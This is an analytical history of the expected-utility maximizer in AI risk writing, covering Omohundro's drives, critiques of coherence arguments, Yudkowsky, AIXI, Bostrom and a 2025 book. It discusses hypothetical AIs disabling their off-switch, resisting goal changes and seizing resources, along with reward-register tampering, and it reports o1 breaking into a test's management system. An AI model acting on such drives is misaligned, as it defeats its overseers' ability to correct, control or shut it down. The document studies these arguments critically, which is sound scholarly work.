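Russell's warning concerns machines designed to optimize a fixed objective. Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued that AI systems of almost any design, including neural networks, theorem provers and evolved programs, would come to behave as expected utility maximizers once they could understand and rewrite their own code. His company, Self-Aware Systems, worked on self-improving software. He set out the argument in two papers and several talks in 2007 and 2008, and extended it to machines with limited computing power in a 2012 book chapter. Omohundro used the rational agent, which Russell and Norvig had offered as a way of organizing the field, to predict how AI systems would behave.

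### The chess robot

Omohundro's main example is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, he predicted that unless its designers are very careful, the robot will resist being unplugged, break into other computers to copy itself, and steal resources. He compared it to a human sociopath with an obsession.

The robot resists being unplugged because it could then no longer play chess. Suppose it expects to win 1,000 games a year for ten years, and there is a 1% chance that its owner will switch it off for good tomorrow. This risk lowers its expected total by 100 wins. If disabling the switch takes as long as five games, a robot that maximizes expected wins will disable it, even though nobody programmed it to protect itself.

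In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) made the same point without utility theory. He reported that his nine-year-old nephew understood it easily, but that people at his lectures had stood up, red in the face, to dispute it.

This part of the argument assumes only that the robot has a goal that more playing time would help it achieve, and that it can predict what the switch does. Omohundro needed another argument to show that all kinds of machines will maximize expected utility.

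### From any design to a utility function

The further argument starts from self-modification, which is one of the most valuable things a system can do because a faster algorithm improves every later game. It is also one of the riskiest, because a mistake that altered the system's goals would misdirect everything it did afterwards. If the designers left those goals implicit in a complicated procedure, a later revision could damage them unnoticed. A system that foresees this has reason to study itself closely and write out its goals before it changes anything. Once it has several goals, such as playing both chess and checkers, it also needs a way to weigh them against each other, which a utility function provides.

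Writing down goals does not by itself make them consistent. To argue that they would become consistent, Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, used the argument from circular preferences that the Pathfinder team had made for expert systems. His example is someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. If each drive costs her $20, every trip from Palo Alto to San Francisco, on to Berkeley and back leaves her $60 poorer. In his 2008 lecture in Memphis, the cities were Memphis, New York and Chicago.

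Omohundro called a flaw of this kind a vulnerability, meaning something that uses up an agent's resources without benefiting it by its own standards. An agent's beliefs can also make it vulnerable. Suppose a program gives each of the two horses in a race a 0.6 chance of winning. It will pay up to 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the first horse wins, and the same for a ticket on the second. A bookmaker who sells it both tickets at that price collects $1.20 and pays out $1 whichever horse wins.

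Philosophers call this a coherence argument. It holds that an agent whose choices do not fit expected utility theory can be led into a sure loss. Von Neumann and Savage had begun with axioms that they thought a rational person should accept. Omohundro thought it was hard to insist that a machine with a complicated history must obey such axioms, and easier to show that it would suffer losses if it broke them. His theorem is that an agent with no vulnerabilities must behave as a rational economic agent, with a utility function and probabilities that it updates by Bayes' rule.

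People have such flaws and survive, so Omohundro had to explain why machines would not keep theirs. He recalled a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours a day for a month. If birds had evolved among shiny bumpers, natural selection would have removed this habit. Selection corrects only the mistakes that animals actually make, and competitors in a market punish only the mistakes they discover, but a self-improving system can search its own design for flaws that nobody has exploited yet and repair them. In 2012 he described rational economic behaviour as a region towards which all self-improving intelligences are drawn. He therefore expected *Homo economicus*, the perfectly rational chooser of economic theory, to fit AI systems much better than it fits people.

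### Drives that follow from almost any goal

In the Summit talk, Omohundro described rational self-improving systems as "devices for converting resources into expected utility". The resources are space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work). An agent can always leave spare resources unused, so having more never lowers the utility it can reach. So whatever its goal, the agent will tend to use its resources more efficiently, protect itself, acquire more resources, and look for new ways to turn them into utility. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) called such tendencies drives because they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

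An agent divides a resource efficiently when one more unit would bring the same benefit in each use. Suppose that the chess robot divides its memory between openings and endgames, and that one more gigabyte would win it 3 extra games a year if used for openings and 5 if used for endgames. Moving a gigabyte from openings to endgames would gain about 2 games a year, and the robot should keep moving memory until the two gains are equal. Omohundro applied the same rule to the sizes of the heart and lungs, and to choosing which memories to keep and which concepts should have their own word.

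Omohundro argued that an AI system would protect its utility function as well as its machinery. If a chess robot's owner changed its goals so that it also played checkers, it would play less chess, which is a loss by its present standards. He allowed three exceptions. An agent could have an odd utility function that refers to its own stored copy, such as one that rewards having a zero stored there instead. An agent short of memory might delete parts of its utility function that it expects never to use. An agent might also add a term that values revenge and show it to rivals to make its threats credible, a case Omohundro credited to Carl Shulman.

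The robot's behavior depends heavily on how its goal is written. If its utility is the number in an internal register that counts its wins, it can do best by increasing the number without playing. If its utility depends on games in the world, changing the register doesn't help. In the 2012 chapter Omohundro added that a robot that values only games played by its original hardware has the strongest reason to protect itself, while one that values good chess by anybody would give up its resources to a player that could use them better. The period the goal covers matters as much. If the robot in the earlier example counts only this week's wins, about 20 games, a 1% risk of being unplugged reduces its expected wins by 0.2. Disabling the switch would reduce them by 5, so it leaves the switch alone.

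Forbidding bad behaviour one case at a time works poorly. Omohundro illustrated this with a robot that robs people at cash machines. Its designers could give it a very low utility for being within ten feet of a cash machine, but the robot still gains from money, so it may rob people eleven feet away or pay someone else to rob them. He expected a ban on self-modification to fail in the same way, because a system could build a second program and improve that instead.

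Omohundro's arguments about what a capable agent would do are informal. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares found them intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical", and offered a mathematical framework for them.

### Rationally-shaped systems

In 2012 Omohundro turned to machines that cannot afford to maximize expected utility exactly. He estimated the cost of the direct calculation for an agent that makes N choices in turn, with S possible sensations and A possible actions each time, as proportional to

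N × S^N × A^N

With ten sensations, four actions and only ten choices, this takes about 10¹⁷ steps, or more than three years at a billion steps a second.

He therefore defined a "rationally-shaped" system, one that a fully rational shaper has chosen from a limited class C. The system has an internal state x. A function T gives its next state from its present state and what it senses, and a function A gives its action in each state. The shaper has a utility function U and probabilities P, and picks the pair of functions with the highest expected utility:

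argmax Σ U(S₁, …, S_N) × P(S₁, …, S_N | A(x₁), …, A(x_N)), for (A, T) in C

The sum runs over the possible sequences of sensations. Evolution, a parent or an AI researcher can act as the shaper, at least approximately.

As the limits on computation loosen, the best system changes. With almost no computation, it takes the same action every time. This is ideal for an agent on a line with a reward at the left end and a punishment at the right, which should always move left. With a little more computation, the best system reacts directly to what it senses. The next kind can do simple learning, as when a player facing two levers of unknown payoff tries both for a while and then keeps to the better one. After that come systems that plan with a model of the world, then systems that reason about their own reasoning, and then systems that improve themselves. The best system carries out the full calculation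 only at the last stage. Each addition of computing power usually improves results less than the one before, so a shaper should stop adding it when the next unit costs more than it gains. Omohundro used this to explain why insects persist alongside mammals.

This is very close to bounded optimality, in which the designer also looks for the best program that a given machine can run. Omohundro's section on limited systems contains no citations, even to Russell and Subramanian. One difference is the treatment of time. Delay was the whole problem for the mail sorter, but in Omohundro's formula the system answers each sensation with one action, so slow thinking is not penalized unless the definition of C already excludes slow programs.

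Both definitions also put the utility function outside the program, which is a problem for Omohundro's claim that the drives apply to limited systems almost as strongly as to fully rational ones. His evidence is that insects expertly avoid predators although their reactions are fixed. But insects flee because evolution favoured those that did, whereas a designer shapes a chess program to serve her own utility function. If that function includes being able to switch the program off, the best program for her is one that lets her do so. The drives return if she leaves this out, or if the program starts to redesign itself and so takes over the designer's role.

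### Flaws that nobody exploits

The coherence argument goes from a premise about what could happen to an agent to a conclusion about what the agent will become. In a paper for a 2012 conference, Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh examined this step and separated a weak claim, that an AI could develop Omohundro's drives, from a strong one, that it very probably would. They thought the weak claim was nearly certain, but that the strong one depended on further assumptions.

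Their main evidence was that people are not expected utility maximizers, yet seldom lose money repeatedly to the same trick. People buy overpriced extended warranties, but nobody drains their savings through a series of trades that brings them back to the goods they started with. A machine equally good at limiting its losses would have little reason to rebuild itself as a maximizer. A maximizer would treat any avoidable loss as a reason to change, but the machine is not yet a maximizer. It might even judge the change dangerous, because a maximizer sacrifices whatever its utility function omits, and the machine might leave out something it values.

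The philosopher Adam Bales developed this point further in 2023. To exploit circular preferences, someone must know about them, want to profit from them, and control the relevant goods. A person who meets these conditions can usually profit in other ways, such as lying or threatening, and consistent preferences don't protect against these. Bales also noted that well-adapted institutions still have circular preferences. Three directors with consistent preferences can vote two to one for plan X over Y, for Y over Z, and for Z over X, yet company boards in competitive markets still decide by majority vote.

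A defender of Omohundro can answer that boards cannot rewrite their members' preferences, whereas his argument is about systems that can rewrite their own. He also said in the 2008 lecture that a system would remove its irrationalities "if it is not too expensive". That depends partly on how long the system expects to last. If a flaw loses its owner $1 a year and repairing it costs $100, the repair is worthwhile over a thousand years but not over ten. The argument is therefore strongest for long-lived systems that can modify themselves easily, and weak for a program that its makers will soon replace.

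Bales found a drawback that is harder to dismiss. To break the loop, the driver must give up one of her three preferences. Suppose she changes herself to prefer Berkeley to Palo Alto. Her later self will pay to go from Palo Alto to Berkeley, which by her present preferences is paying to be worse off. She may still accept the change to avoid the endless fares, but she can't treat it as a pure gain.

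### One repair or a whole utility function

Even a driver who wants to stop going in circles doesn't need a utility function. She can refuse to move to any city she likes less than one she has already left. From Palo Alto she drives to San Francisco, but she won't go on to Berkeley, because she likes it less than Palo Alto. She has paid for one trip, which she wanted to make. No assignment of utilities to the three cities reproduces her choices, because she leaves Palo Alto for San Francisco when she starts in Palo Alto, but stays in Palo Alto when she has come from Berkeley.

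The same rule protects the chooser in Simon's model, who cannot always compare two jobs. She might otherwise leave one job for another that she cannot compare with it, then return to the first at lower pay. The rule stops her from returning. It requires some memory, but no probabilities and no common scale for salary and climate.

Omohundro's best reply is that each such rule fixes one kind of flaw, and that a single utility function may take less work to maintain than many special rules. That could be true, but the theorem does not cover engineering effort.

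The theorem also requires more than avoiding sure losses. Bales pointed out that nobody has shown that violating one of the four axioms exposes a system to a sure loss. This axiom requires a middling outcome to be exactly as good as some gamble between a better and a worse one. A system might violate it by always paying a penny to avoid a risk of some disaster, whether the risk is one in ten or one in a trillion. This may be unwise, but nobody can use it to guarantee the system a loss, because each payment makes the system a little safer. A formal theory of choice can do without the axiom, but it then restricts behaviour less.

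A more basic difficulty is that maximizing expected utility barely restricts behaviour by itself. A sales representative who visits customers in Palo Alto, San Francisco and Berkeley on successive days drives the same circle as Omohundro's traveller and wastes nothing. An observer can describe anyone's behaviour as maximizing utility by supposing that the person values each place at the time they go there. Bales concluded that we learn nothing about what a machine will do from knowing that it will maximize *some* utility function. Predictions require further assumptions about the function, such as that it is simple and concerns the state of the world rather than the machine's own movements. Armstrong and his colleagues likewise thought that Omohundro's general statements held only for agents with fairly simple goals.

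Both critics saw some value in the argument. Bales thought that competition and selection would push advanced systems some way towards maximizing expected utility, especially in dealings where others are likely to exploit them. He recommended using expected utility as one model among several. Armstrong and his colleagues compared Omohundro's agent to supply and demand curves in economics, which are useful because people can ask how a real case departs from them.

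The drives depend less on maximization than the order of Omohundro's argument suggests. A chess robot that satisfices might accept a 95% chance of winning 100 games. If the only thing that could stop it is a 2% chance that its owner will unplug it first, it does nothing about the switch, because its chance of success is already 98%. If the chance of being unplugged rises to 20%, it will look for a way to reduce it. Such a robot interferes with its owner less often than a maximizer would, and once it has won its 100 games it has no further use for computers or money. It can still be dangerous before then, and a designer who wanted it to leave the switch alone would have to include that in its goal.

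### The sources Omohundro named

Omohundro openly drew his model of rationality from von Neumann's work on microeconomics. In the abstract of his first paper on the subject, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), he wrote that self-improving systems converge on an architecture that comes from this work. *The Basic AI Drives* refers back to that paper for this foundation.

In the Summit talk, Omohundro credited von Neumann and Morgenstern with the theory of choice under known odds, and Leonard Savage, Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann with extending it to unknown odds. He said the resulting theory was in every graduate economics text. In the 2008 lecture he named only von Neumann, whose work he dated to 1945, and "Aumann and others" in the early 1960s.

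In lecture slides, Omohundro (2011) traced rational economic agents to von Neumann's microeconomics of the 1940s. He then turned to the AI literature, listing Russell and Norvig's rational-agent approach and the work of Marcus Hutter, a theorist of ideal agents.

In the 2012 chapter, Omohundro wrote that rational economic behaviour "has become the foundation for modern artificial intelligence". In support he cited Russell and Norvig's textbook, which he called the most widely used in AI, and a 2005 monograph by Hutter. For the mathematics, he cited von Neumann and Morgenstern on known odds, and Savage (1954) and Anscombe and Aumann (1963) on unknown odds. He referred readers to the economics textbook by Andreu Mas-Colell and colleagues (1995) for a modern treatment.

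## The maximizer in Yudkowsky, Hutter and Bostrom

Unlike Omohundro, Eliezer Yudkowsky seldom told his readers where his model of rationality came from. He began writing about the dangers of advanced AI several years before Omohundro, and in 2000 he helped to found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His first long work on how to make an AI safe already describes a program that chooses by expected utility, though he called the quantity "desirability".

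### Desirability

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, starts from goals, much as Newell and Simon did. A mind that pursues a goal has an image of the world as it is and an image of the world as the mind wants it to be, and it chooses actions that it predicts will lead to the second. He calls the ends that a system values for their own sake supergoals, and the steps towards them subgoals.

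Unlike the General Problem Solver, Yudkowsky's system assigns numerical values to its goals. It calculates the desirability of a step from the events it predicts the step will lead to, so a step with an 83% chance of leading to an event worth 14.81 is worth 12.29. With enough computing power, the system could do without subgoals and calculate "expected supergoal fulfillment for each possible action", which is the expected utility formula with a different name for utility. Yudkowsky describes this calculation as the ideal that a well-designed system should see itself as approximating.

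In his main example, an AI wants a loud noise, which is worth 100 to it. It has a camera, a microphone and a monitor that it can flash. During a storm it notices that flashes of light often come just before loud noises, and it becomes 80% confident that the flashes cause them. If they do, a flash brings a noise 95% of the time. There is also a 1% chance that real lightning will strike at the right moment. Flashing the monitor costs 1, so its value is

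100 × (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.95) − 1 = 75.19

Doing nothing is worth 0.95, because lightning may strike anyway. The AI flashes the monitor, and no thunder follows. Silence is unlikely if flashes cause thunder and nearly certain if they don't, so Bayes' rule lowers its confidence:

| Failed flashes so far | Confidence that flashes cause thunder | Advantage of flashing over doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
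| 0 | 80% | 74.24 |
| 1 | 17% | 14.68 |
| 2 | 1% | −0.07 |

After two failures, the AI gives up. Yudkowsky wanted to show that a machine could learn from failure without any equivalent of pain or frustration.

He also thought that the AI would make the same choices whether it considered one attempt at a time or a whole series, but he did not prove this. It is true if the AI wants a single noise, because each failure makes the next attempt look worse, but not if the AI wants ten. In that case, a third flash has a 0.94% chance of revealing a method that would be worth about 93 on each of the nine later occasions. That chance is worth nearly 8, far more than the 0.07 the flash loses on average, so the AI should try again.

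Statisticians had studied such problems since the 1930s. Yudkowsky reported that he had searched briefly, online and in an encyclopedia of cognitive science, and had not found the idea that a failed action is evidence against the hypothesis behind it. He asked readers for better search terms. This suggests that he derived the scheme from Bayes' rule himself instead of taking it from a textbook on AI or decision theory.

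His defence of goal-directed choice is also informal. He argues that an AI that always picked the first option in alphabetical order would take actions that cancelled each other out and, if it could modify itself, would soon wreck its own mind. This is a good argument against arbitrary choice, but a program that satisfices also avoids the problem.

Yudkowsky found a place for heuristics within this scheme. A traveller who always leaves for the airport 30 minutes early wastes that time on most trips. But being late means losing a ticket and perhaps a day, and she can't list everything that might delay her, so the rule has the best expected payoff over many trips. Yudkowsky justified such rules by the full calculation of expected payoff, whereas Simon had recommended them because people can't do that calculation.

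### Targets and utility functions

By 2004 Yudkowsky was writing about utility functions. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), he warned that an AI trained to make people smile might acquire a utility function that it could satisfy by covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He thought that keeping a goal fixed while an AI rewrote itself was fairly straightforward in theory, and that the hard part was specifying a goal that would not lead the AI to wipe out humanity.

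Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should pursue what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Box A has the higher expected utility given Fred's beliefs, while box B has the higher expected utility given the facts. Yudkowsky says that Fred's "volition" is for box B.

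The proposal does not assume that people have utility functions. Yudkowsky calls self-contradictory wishes "muddle", as when someone would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity may outweigh a muddled one held by 60%. "Coherent" in the title therefore refers to agreement among people, while a coherence argument is about consistency within one agent. If people's wishes are too chaotic to predict, the young AI should call a programmer or shut itself down. This threshold rule is closer to Simon's approach than to a formula that always returns a best action.

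Yudkowsky (2006) wrote about targets instead of utilities in the opening sections of "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a draft chapter for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He defined an optimization process as "a system which hits small targets in large search spaces" and so produces coherent effects in the world. His example is a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will end up at the airport. Newell had recommended predicting a system's behaviour from its goals for much the same reason.

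This definition requires only a way to tell better outcomes from worse ones, not a maximizer. Of all the ways to arrange the atoms in a Toyota Corolla, only a tiny fraction make a working car, so the Corolla is highly optimized, but it isn't optimal, because faster and safer cars are possible. Natural selection also counts as an optimization process, and so would Simon's chess player, who looks for a winning position without asking whether it is the best one.

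Yudkowsky used the idea of a target to answer people who thought that any powerful AI would remove the constraints on its behaviour. He argued that an AI that can rewrite its own goals still needs a reason to do so, and its present goals give it none. He said he would refuse a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he doesn't want people to die. Omohundro applied the same reasoning a year or two later to the chess robot whose owner wants it to play checkers.

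The chapter's later sections give the clearest view of what Yudkowsky had been reading. He lists the fields that someone working on the problem should study, starting with decision theory, followed by evolutionary psychology and probability theory, and ending with the field traditionally known as artificial intelligence. He cites three pages on the risks of AI in Russell and Norvig's textbook, calling them an exception in a field that ignored the subject, but he does not cite their definition of a rational agent. MIRI also published these sections in Korean, in *전세계적 위험에 인공지능이 미칠 수 있는 긍정적•부정적 영향*.

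Yudkowsky cites the physicist E. T. Jaynes on probability. Jaynes's *Probability Theory* (2003) presents Bayesian statistics as an extension of logic, and Yudkowsky uses Jaynes to explain why people mistake their own ignorance for a property of things. The book also has two chapters on decision theory, so anyone who learned Bayesian statistics from it would also have come across expected utility.

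An abridged version of the chapter appeared as Yudkowsky (2012), *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, with a reply by the philosopher Colin Allen. Allen called it "facile" to say that programmers need only Bayesian probability theory to build an AI that discovers the orbits of the planets. He also objected that engineers start from existing designs and improve them through repeated testing, a process that is far from guaranteed to reach an optimum. Simon had described his factory rules in similar terms.

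### The penny and the switch

Yudkowsky made expected utility explicit in his blog posts. In "Terminal Values and Instrumental Values" (November 2007), he wrote the formula as a few lines of code. He defended it in "The Allais Paradox" (January 2008), using a puzzle from the French economist Maurice Allais that psychologists had often tested on people.

In the first part of the puzzle, people choose between $24,000 for certain and a 33/34 chance of $27,000. In the second, they choose between a 34% chance of $24,000 and a 33% chance of $27,000. Many take the certain money in the first part and the chance at the larger prize in the second. No utilities can justify both answers, because the second choice is equivalent to a 34% chance of facing the first (0.34 × 33/34 = 0.33).

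Yudkowsky showed how to take money from someone with these preferences. In his example, he rolls a hundred-sided die at noon, and the game continues only if it shows 34 or less. A switch then decides the prize: position A pays $24,000, and position B gives a 33/34 chance of $27,000. The switch starts at A. Before noon, the player prefers a 33% chance of $27,000 to a 34% chance of $24,000, so she pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the game continues, she prefers the certain $24,000, so she pays a second penny to move the switch back to A.

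This is a coherence argument, like Omohundro's story of the three cities. The player can avoid the loss in the same way, by never paying to undo her own earlier choice.

Later in 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated online whether an AI could rapidly improve its own abilities. The book that collects the debate also includes Yudkowsky's later paper "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics". By the time he wrote that paper, he was drawing directly on economics.

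### AIXI

Marcus Hutter developed the mathematics of the maximizer much further. In the early 2000s he worked at a Swiss research institute with Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose design for a self-improving program Yudkowsky cited in 2006. Hutter published AIXI, his model of an ideal agent, in 2000 and gave a book-length account of it in *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005).

AIXI acts in a series of steps. At each step it chooses an action a, then receives an observation o and a numerical reward r. At step k, with m as the last step, it chooses

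a_k = argmax Σ … max Σ (r_k + … + r_m) × Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

The final sum covers every computer program q that would have produced exactly this history of observations and rewards in response to these actions. Each program is a hypothesis about how the world works. Every extra bit in its length ℓ(q) halves its weight, so simpler explanations count for more. AIXI plans through the alternating maximums and sums, assuming that it will choose the best action at each later step and averaging over what it might then observe.

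Suppose that AIXI faces two levers and that only two programs fit its experience so far. Under both, the left lever pays 1. The right lever pays nothing under a 10-bit program and 6 under a 13-bit program. The shorter program has eight times the weight of the longer one, so their probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9. With one step left, the right lever is worth 6/9, or 0.67, and AIXI pulls the left one. With two steps left, it tries the right lever first:

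1/9 × (6 + 6) + 8/9 × (0 + 1) = 2.22

Pulling the left lever twice gives only 2. AIXI can therefore use the formula to work out when to experiment, which Yudkowsky's AI could not do from one flash at a time.

Hutter combined two older theories. The planning part is sequential decision theory, which Richard Bellman had developed at RAND in the 1950s as dynamic programming. The weights come from Ray Solomonoff's 1960s work on algorithmic probability, a way of predicting any sequence by considering all the programs that could generate it. Hutter cites both men and Russell and Norvig's textbook. He assumes, without giving a coherence argument, that an agent should maximize its expected total reward, and asks how it could do so without knowing anything about its environment beforehand.

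No computer can run AIXI. Finding the weights requires determining which programs produce its history of observations, but some programs run for a very long time before producing the next observation, and others run forever without producing it. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can distinguish the two. Hutter also defined a limited version that considers only programs up to a length l and runs each for at most t operations per step. Its time per choice is proportional to t × 2^l. If l is 100 bits, about a dozen typed characters, a machine doing a billion operations a second would need some 40 trillion years per choice, even with t = 1.

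Hutter argued that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, but he and Jan Leike later weakened this claim. In "Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" (2015), they showed that every possible agent satisfies one of his criteria for optimality, and that AIXI's behaviour depends on the programming language in which it writes its hypotheses. In an unsuitable language, AIXI may believe that any departure from some arbitrary routine would end all reward, and never test this belief.

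AIXI maximizes the reward signal itself, whatever its designers wanted the signal to measure. Yudkowsky warned in 2004 about an AI that tries to get its reward button pressed, and his warning applies to AIXI if AIXI can find a way to control the button.

### Bostrom's undemanding agent

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, assumed much less rationality in his argument. Bostrom (2012) defended two theses in *The Superintelligent Will*. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, such as counting the grains of sand on an island. He compares this to David Hume's view that beliefs alone do not motivate anyone, but argues that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some means are useful for almost any goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's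 examples are survival, unchanged final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

He credits Omohundro with pioneering papers on the second thesis but dislikes the word "drive". He notes that people have no drive to fill out their tax returns, although nearly all of them have reason to.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He says an agent can be superintelligent without being fully rational in every area. He also rejects Omohundro's reason for expecting consistency, because an agent that never bets, or expects to meet no clever bookmakers, loses little from inconsistent probabilities and may save effort by leaving them as they are. He compares some of these agents to the sea squirt, which digests part of its brain after attaching itself to a rock.

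Most of Bostrom's argument therefore works for any competent planner. Maximization matters most in a footnote about an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. Suppose it has made them and is 99% sure that it counted correctly. If each check halves the remaining doubt, the first raises its chance of success by 0.5 percentage points and the tenth by about 0.001. If checks have no drawback and it has no better option, a maximizer will keep checking and acquire more resources to do so. If each check has a drawback equivalent to losing 0.05 percentage points, it will stop after four. A satisficer whose aspiration level is 99% won't check at all.

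Bostrom's conclusion about unlimited resources therefore depends on the agent losing almost nothing by making more effort. He thinks this could be true of a superintelligence without rivals, because it could start settling a large part of the universe by launching one self-copying spacecraft. He accepts that an agent with equally powerful competitors, or without an easy way to travel through space, might gain too little from further expansion to justify the resources it would use.

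### Who cites whom

The bibliographies show how differently these writers treated their sources:

| Text | Von Neumann and Morgenstern | Savage | Russell and Norvig | Other works on reasoning and choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) | No | No | No | Tversky and Kahneman |
| Yudkowsky, draft chapter (2006) | No | No | Yes, on the risks of AI | Jaynes; Schmidhuber |
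| Yudkowsky, abridged chapter (2012) | No | No | No | Jaynes; Schmidhuber |
| Omohundro, book chapter (2012) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Anscombe and Aumann; Mas-Colell and colleagues; Hutter |
| Bostrom, *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) | No | No | Yes, on the value of information | Parfit; Omohundro |

Neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom lists anything by Simon or any RAND publication in these works. In Bostrom's paper, von Neumann's name appears only in "von Neumann probes", which are self-copying spacecraft. The only item from a weapons laboratory in Yudkowsky's 2001 reference list is a 1946 Los Alamos report on whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere.

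The article by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1986) is the closest to decision theory in that list. The two psychologists showed that people choose differently when the same options are worded differently, and they used von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory as the standard that people fail to meet. Yudkowsky could therefore have learned of the theory through psychology. But the missing citations are weak evidence of what he knew, because by 2001 expected utility was familiar enough to use without a reference.

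The risk writers also influenced the textbook. In their third edition (2010), Russell and Norvig cite Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter and Omohundro's paper on AI drives as sources for the concern that AI should be friendly. They report Yudkowsky's advice that designers should build in friendliness from the start but expect their designs to have flaws and their robots to change over time. They summarize the task as giving machines utility functions that stay friendly through those changes. They also mention Omohundro's point that even a chess program could be dangerous. Bostrom cited this edition two years later.

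### The premise in 2025

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) for the general public, and their argument does not rest on a theorem about preferences. They describe intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world. They argue that engineers train a modern AI until it succeeds at hard tasks, rather than writing its goals, and that training favours systems that keep going when they meet obstacles. Such a system, in their view, will act as if it wants things. They expect these wants to differ from what its makers intended, much as evolution gave people a taste for sweetness that now leads them to artificial sweeteners.

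One of their examples is OpenAI's model o1, which had to break into a server during a security test. A setup mistake had left the server off, but the model found a way into the system that managed the test, started the server and obtained the secret file. This shows that o1 persisted within a task, but not that it had any aim that outlasted the task, and the book's conclusion also requires such an aim.

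Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the book relies on "vague theoretical arguments" illustrated with parables and analogies. They run a company that aims to automate work, so they have a commercial interest in the answer, but it is fair to ask for more evidence than analogies with evolution can give.

People still make the coherence argument, often adding that any maximizer will ignore rules and seek resources without limit. Critics answer, much as Bales did, that a utility function can also cover an agent's own actions. For example, a trading program could score 1 for making the trade a pure profit-maximizer would make if that trade is legal, and 1 for making no trade if it is illegal. The program would maximize its utility and never break the law on purpose.

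Such a program is harder to train than a pure profit-maximizer because profits are known every day, while a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. One way to build it is to train the profit-maximizer first, then train a second system to copy only its legal trades. This method might double the cost, and it fails if the first system is already dangerous.

A defender of Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore give up the theorem and argue that systems with unlimited aims will be easier to train and will outcompete cautious ones, and that AIs which design their successors will discard restrictions that get in the way. These are claims about engineering and markets, and the evidence on them is mixed. Chess programs consider only legal moves and still beat every human player, but a company racing to build the most capable system may not want to accept restrictions of that kind.

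## RAND, economics or the textbook: where AI risk writing got its maximizer

In every case so far, from Simon's house seller to Bostrom's paperclip maker, the agent judges an act by its results. The agents differ in how they score those results, whether they allow for uncertainty, and when they stop.

| Case | What counts as success | How it represents uncertainty | What stops the computation | Describes people or prescribes behaviour |
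|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon's satisficer (1955) | An option that reaches the aspiration level | It doesn't, though the level moves with experience | The first good enough option | Describes people |
| Logic Theorist (1956) | A proof | It doesn't | The first proof, or running out of time, storage or subproblems | Describes people |
| General Problem Solver (1958) | An object that matches the goal | It doesn't | The first match | Describes people |
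| A* (1968) | The cheapest path | It doesn't, because the costs are known | The goal has the lowest f | Prescribes |
| MYCIN (1970s) | Drugs that cover the likely organisms | Certainty factors | No relevant rule is left | Prescribes |
| Feldman and Sproull's monkey (1977) | The highest expected utility | Probabilities | More planning would use up more than it could add | Prescribes |
| Pathfinder (from 1983) | The highest expected utility for the patient | Probabilities, later in a Bayesian network | No further question is worth its cost | Prescribes |
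| Textbook rational agent (1995) | The best expected performance | An expectation based on percepts and knowledge | Nothing in the definition | Prescribes |
| Bounded optimality (1995) | The best average utility the machine can reach | The designer's probabilities for environments | Whatever rule the best program contains | Prescribes |
| AIXI (2000) | The highest expected total reward | Weights on all programs that fit the history | Nothing, and no computer can finish it | Prescribes an ideal |
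| Yudkowsky's Friendly AI (2001) | The most expected fulfilment of its supergoals | Probabilities updated by Bayes' rule | Rules of thumb that approximate the full calculation | Prescribes |
| Omohundro's self-improving system (2007) | The highest expected utility | Probabilities updated by Bayes' rule | Nothing, until he added limits on computing in 2012 | Neither: predicts machines |
| Bostrom's superintelligence (2012) | Whatever its final goal is | Left open | Left open | Neither: predicts machines |

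Newell and Simon offered GPS as a theory of how people think, and Pathfinder's designers used expected utility as a standard for good advice. Omohundro and Bostrom forecast how machines that nobody had yet built would behave. Expected utility can be a sound standard even if nobody meets it, but their forecasts would be wrong if no machine behaved as they described.

The builders of the working programs all chose a stopping rule for them. AIXI, Omohundro's 2007 system and the textbook agent have none, and risk writers worry most about an agent with no reason to stop. Methods for optimizing and for handling uncertainty also entered AI separately. A* found the best path without probabilities, MYCIN handled uncertain evidence without utilities, and Feldman and Sproull's planner used both probabilities and utilities.

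### Three possible sources

An AI risk writer in 2001 or 2007 could have found this kind of agent in several places. A writer who took it from RAND's Cold War research would probably cite RAND papers, argue about threats and deterrence, and have teachers or colleagues who had worked there. One who took it from the AI textbook would probably use Russell and Norvig's terms, such as percepts and performance measures, and cite their chapter on agents. One who took it from economics and Bayesian statistics would probably cite von Neumann, Savage and microeconomics textbooks.

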